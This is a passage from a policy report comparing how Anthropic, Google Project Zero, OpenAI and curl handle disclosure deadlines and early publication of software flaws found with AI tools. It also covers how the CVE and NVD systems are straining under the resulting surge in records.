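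Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In both cases, it says it will agree on a timetable with the vendor. One company cannot fix a flawed standard by changing its own code, because products from different makers have to keep working together.

No deadline is long enough for a product that nobody maintains any more. In an article whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), Melissa Hathaway lists unsupported legacy systems among the growing risks and calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching. Owners of such systems need to know about a flaw so that they can isolate or replace the equipment, but publishing the flaw at the deadline alerts attackers at the same time.

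Fixes also take time to reach users. For 46 of the 57 fixed reports in its tracker, Project Zero had no date when it knew that any user's device was protected. An upstream project can therefore meet a 30-day deadline while most of its users remain exposed. Project Zero argues that a longer wait would not protect them either, because attackers can work from the public fix. This argument is persuasive for software that attackers watch closely, but less so for thousands of small projects, unless attackers have automated the search for security fixes there too.

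### How the finders' policies differ

| | Anthropic | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | 30 days | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | No fixed deadline |
| Other flaws | 45 days | Same as above | No fixed deadline |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days | May publish |
| Extension | 14 days, if a fix is progressing | Rare exceptions only | Not needed |
| Full details after a fix | 30 days later | On the original deadline | Usually with the vendor's consent |

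Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, if a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator and will still publish on the deadline. Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree with the maintainer on a pace they can sustain.

Anthropic's shorter limit for serious flaws makes severity ratings more important. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating over Claude's, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gets 45 days even if Claude's rating would have given 30. Such disagreements are probably common, because Claude has put far more flaws in the top two severity bands than maintainers have. Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because, as Silvanovich argues, severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to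 find it. Her team can use a single rule partly because it reports only flaws with substantial impact. She says vendors can reasonably treat low-quality reports differently.

Project Zero also wanted a rule that a computer could apply. With so many more reports, the team could no longer negotiate with vendors over grace periods or whether a bug counted as fixed. The new rule makes both negotiations unnecessary. Shepherd's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* (2026) notes that the rule will apply to open-source maintainers as well as companies.

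OpenAI started from a similar forecast and reached the opposite conclusion. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need more time and closer collaboration to fix. OpenAI therefore left its timelines open-ended. It made that decision in June 2025, before most of the evidence about AI-assisted attacks was available. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) keeps disclosures private by default, but the company may publish without consent if a maintainer is unresponsive or has not acted "with appropriate diligence", or if it considers publication essential to the public interest. Maintainers face less pressure from OpenAI as a result, but they have no date to plan around.

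A dated example shows how the two deadline policies compare. Suppose a finder reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027 and the vendor patches it on 20 January. Anthropic would publish full details on 19 February. Project Zero would wait until 4 April, 90 days after the report. (Silvanovich doesn't specify what happens to reports that are already open when the limit drops to 60 days; this assumes they keep their original date.)

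If the patch arrives on 5 March instead, Project Zero would still publish on 4 April, which gives users 30 days to update. Anthropic's deadline would pass on 3 February, or on 17 February with an extension. Attackers could then read about the flaw 16 to 30 days before there was a patch.

By 2028, Project Zero will publish sooner than Anthropic when a vendor fixes a flaw early. If the same flaw were reported to the vendor on 4 January 2028 and patched on 20 January, Project Zero would publish the details on 3 February, 30 days after the report, and Anthropic would publish on 19 February, 30 days after the patch. If the vendor took 29 days to produce a patch, Project Zero would publish one day later.

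All this assumes that finders follow their own rules. In mid-2026, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 due to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers of overdue high and critical flaws another 30 days, after which it plans to publish under the policy that starts in January. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that those flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. The new deadlines exclude findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to them.

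### When 45 reports arrive at once

Each deadline applies to a single flaw, but maintainers increasingly receive many at once. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure organisation disclose.io, reports that the security company Mandiant used AI agents to find more than 100 confirmed critical flaws in two days while working on a single incident.

Imagine a smaller case, in which a project that can fix two vulnerabilities a week receives 45 valid reports on the same day. It needs more than 22 weeks to fix them all:

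| Deadline | Fixed in time | Published unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 | 37 |
| 45 days | 12 | 33 |
| 90 days | 25 | 20 |

Even a 90-day deadline would make 20 flaws public before they were fixed. To meet a 45-day deadline, the project would have to fix flaws three and a half times as fast. A longer deadline would help, but so would more maintainers, or a finder who supplied patches good enough to merge after a quick review.

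Pacing reports, as Anthropic proposes, would avoid the missed deadlines. If the finder sent two reports a week, the project could fix each one within days. But the last report would go out about five months after the first, and the last flaw would be fixed no sooner than if the finder had sent everything at once. The delay would come before each report, when no disclosure deadline applies. During those months an attacker could find any of the unreported flaws, and the maintainers, not knowing about them, could not fix the worst ones first or switch off a vulnerable feature.

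## What should be public before a fix, and who keeps the record?

A disclosure deadline sets the day when full details come out, but finders and projects can also publish something sooner. Project Zero, Anthropic and curl have each tried this:

| | Project Zero | Anthropic | curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | All those it reports | Those it has reported or plans to report | Low and medium severity |
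| Product named early | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severity shown early | No | Yes, once reported | Yes |
| Technical details shown early | No | No | Yes |

### Project Zero's early notices

On 29 July 2025 Project Zero began a trial called Reporting Transparency, which Google's Big Sleep also joined. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the name of the vendor or project, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. The first six notices covered two flaws in Windows, one in a Dolby decoder and three in BigWave, apparently an internal Google product, according to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*.

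The trial targets the upstream patch gap, the delay before upstream fixes reach downstream products. Suppose a phone maker builds another company's video decoder into its phones. A notice that the decoder has a flaw lets the phone maker ask the decoder's developers when a fix is coming and set aside time to test it. Otherwise, it might not learn of the flaw until they release the fix.

Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because they leave out technical details and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. He called them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". How much a notice helps depends on the product it names. Attackers learn almost nothing from the word "Windows", but the tracker also lists two flaws reported on 29 October 2026 in libhevc, a library for a single video format. An attacker with an AI bug finder learns from that entry that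 libhevc is worth searching, and roughly how long the flaws will last. Attackers already search video code, so the extra help is probably small, but nobody has measured it.

Willis acknowledged that vendors with no downstream dependents may get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix. He thought a single rule for everyone was worth this drawback because these vendors accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports.

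Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws listed at the time were in Google's own products. Later entries support that reply, since Google Project Zero recorded that the three flaws in Google's BigWave took 199 to 201 days to fix. Google still chooses whose software to examine, but it has published its own delays as well as those of other vendors.

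Willis promised to share the trial's findings. As of 3 November 2026, Project Zero still called it a trial, and its tracker linked to no results. The tracker can't show whether the upstream patch gap has shrunk. Its column for the first date a user's device is known to have the fix says "Unknown" for most entries from 2026 and for 19 of the 38 from 2025. In all 11 dated cases from 2026, the vendor ships updates to users itself, and the date is the day of the fix. The clearest measurement of a gap is for one Samsung flaw, whose fix reached the Galaxy S24 Ultra three weeks after the company made it on 7 October 2025.

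### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

Both attackers and defenders can learn less from Anthropic's ledger. Each entry is a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a document. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the hash.

Suppose that on 1 March a finder writes "Project X, image.c, line 210: writes past the end of a buffer" and publishes only the hash of that sentence, say 4f9c…e2. Readers learn nothing about Project X. In June, after the fix, the finder publishes the sentence. Anyone can now compute its hash, get 4f9c…e2, and conclude that the finder had the sentence by 1 March.

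Hashing a sentence this short would be risky, because an attacker could hash thousands of guesses about Project X until one matched. Anthropic makes guessing impractical by hashing a much longer document, which includes the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of the proof of concept.

Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project only when the disclosure period ends, so until then a company that uses the software can't tell from the ledger that it is at risk. The ledger mainly benefits Anthropic, which can show that it did not make up its findings afterwards, and outsiders who want to check its claims. Anthropic never removes a hash, even for a finding it withdraws, so outsiders can count the withdrawals.

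The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than its hashes. In May 2026, Anthropic presented the ledger as proof of both a finding's existence and when the company had committed to it. By November, it was warning that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. An outsider could establish a date independently only with a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

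VulnCheck, a vulnerability data company, has audited the ledger twice. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed flaws in it, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. The ledger also lacked the one CVE that Anthropic had named when it announced Project Glasswing, though Anthropic has since added it. Several flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity compared these to an OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic reported well after another company, AISLE, had found it and supplied a fix.

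In the second audit, in late summer, Garrity found roughly one flaw with an earlier patch for every eleven that the ledger marked as fixed. He also counted more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), which made him doubt Anthropic's claimed accuracy. That inference is shaky because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits a finding's details, since the edited document needs a new hash. His complaint about timing is stronger. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the listed reveal dates did not show when the public could first read the details.

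### curl's public reports

Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report low and medium severity vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub, where its code is hosted. High and critical ones are still reported privately on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure of the severity can also use HackerOne, and the team will tell them which category applies. In recent years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

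Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone can then comment on whether the issue is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The team labels it as an ordinary bug or a low- or medium-severity vulnerability, and merges a fix as soon as it has one that works. It also drafts the security advisory in public, but sends the details to the CVE database only when it releases a version with the fix. The next release is due on 9 December, so a flaw reported on the rule's first day could be public for more than six weeks before most users could install a fixed version or their security tools picked up the CVE record.

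curl adopted the rule because its maintainers were overloaded. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, does not expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share it. He also expects better fixes. Whenever curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers run AI tools on the fixes to look for omissions and similar mistakes, and he would like them to do that before the release. Linux distributions can also follow the fixes earlier.

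Stenberg admits attackers get "a slightly longer window of opportunity" at users' expense, and says he sees no way to avoid it. Attackers can read each report as soon as it arrives, and it often includes a working proof of concept. Users lose less from this than they once would have, because attackers with AI tools can already learn a lot from a public fix. But until the team has written a fix, secrecy still protects users from anyone who hasn't found the flaw themselves.

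The rule also depends on getting the severity right. Stenberg thinks reporters are unlikely to post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because they almost never understate their findings. His reasoning doesn't cover mistakes by curl's own team. If the team rates a flaw as medium and somebody later finds a more damaging way to use it, the details will already be public.

In his weekly email of 14 November, Stenberg (2026) reported more than 50 public submissions since the change. That total may include the 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which he copied into the public tracker himself. Another 18 CVE records were waiting for the December release. He gave no figures on how much outsiders had helped.

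### How a flaw enters the shared record

Most organisations rely on CVE records, often through software that checks their systems automatically, rather than on curl's issue tracker or Anthropic's ledger. By October 2024, more than 400 organisations in 40 countries could issue these records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). curl is one of these issuers. The issuer assigns each vulnerability a number and writes a short description of it.

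The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then "enriches" the record by adding a severity score, machine-readable identifiers for the affected products, and the type of weakness (Energy Central, 2025). A company's scanner can match the product identifiers against a list of installed software. Without the identifiers, the scanner may miss a flaw whose record has been public for weeks.

The number of records has grown faster than forecasters expected. In February 2026, FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 59,427 for the year, with a 90% range of 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). Gamblin used a lower FIRST forecast of 43,757 and found the count through April running 46% above it (*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, 2026). He attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations. FIRST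 then raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

That was also far too low. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 100,222 by 13 November and a lower count of 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. The total was just over 67,000 in mid-September. If records keep arriving as fast as they have since then, the year will end above 120,000, beyond the top of FIRST's original range.

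VulnCheck's Josh Bressers says AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing, but VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Even if Anthropic paced its reports perfectly, it would make little difference to the databases.

### What NIST stopped doing

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to try to enrich every record. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST (2026) reported that submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

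Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to have been exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST still lists the remaining records but does not schedule them for enrichment. It also set aside its backlog from before March 2026 and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the issuer had already supplied one.

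NIST concedes that these criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and it lets people request enrichment by email. But someone has to know that a flaw matters before they can ask. The policy probably works least well for obscure libraries inside other products, since people who use those products may not know the libraries are there.

It also makes the issuer's judgement more important. A maintainer who issues a record knows the code but may want to play down a flaw. An outside issuer has less reason to do so, but may not know how people use the software.

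### Trivial flaws and unreliable scores

Projects can't keep minor flaws out of the record just by declining to issue a CVE. curl considered dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities, but Stenberg explains that the CVE programme has an appeals process, so if curl refuses a record for an actual vulnerability, another body will issue one. curl would then probably have less say over the description and severity, and users would still ask about the flaw.

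The curl project can classify a finding as an ordinary bug if it is far-fetched, for example because it depends on a combination of options no real application is likely to use. Stenberg says that creating CVE records for such bugs protects no users and makes work for curl and everyone who has to respond. Flaws that are real but hardly matter are more difficult, because curl still has to record them.

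Those records make it harder to find the ones that do matter. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and that this share has stayed stable as the total has risen. A missing score doesn't help the person choosing patches find those flaws, and an inflated score can be almost as unhelpful. If a company had time to patch 500 of 1,000 flaws, and Claude and the maintainers rated them as differently as they did in Anthropic's ledger, the maintainers would put 513 in the top two severity bands and Claude would put 915 there.

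Even accurate severity scores only measure how much harm a flaw could do. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and what the business would lose. CISA has made a similar shift, directing federal agencies to prioritise flaws by real-world risk and ending its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

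This approach has its own gaps. Evidence of exploitation comes only after someone has been attacked, and Google's researchers found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and exploit critical flaws (Greig, 2026). Checking exposure also requires knowing which products a record covers, but Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said that "a huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable identifier (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

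### Who pays for the record

The nonprofit MITRE runs the CVE programme under a contract with CISA. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes that the US government has been the programme's only funder from the start, and proposes that other countries share the cost and the governance. The contract almost lapsed in April 2025, which showed the risk of relying on one funder. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that CISA extended it at the last minute, while rival organisations were already forming to replace the system.

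The programme's funding now looks safer. ThreatBeat (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the programme appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reported that Congress is also considering a proposal to formalise the programme, though officials warned that rigid rules could stop it from adapting.

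In September 2026, CISA committed to sustaining the programme and published a plan to improve its records. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon told Starks that the programme could already measure many of the proposed signs of quality but doesn't share the results. Without those figures, outsiders can't easily tell whether the records are improving.

The government has also launched Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts told Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that Gold Eagle's promises were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. This money may not reach the NVD, which belongs to a different department and has a separate budget. Even if the CVE programme's funding is secure, many records could still lack the scores and product identifiers that users need.
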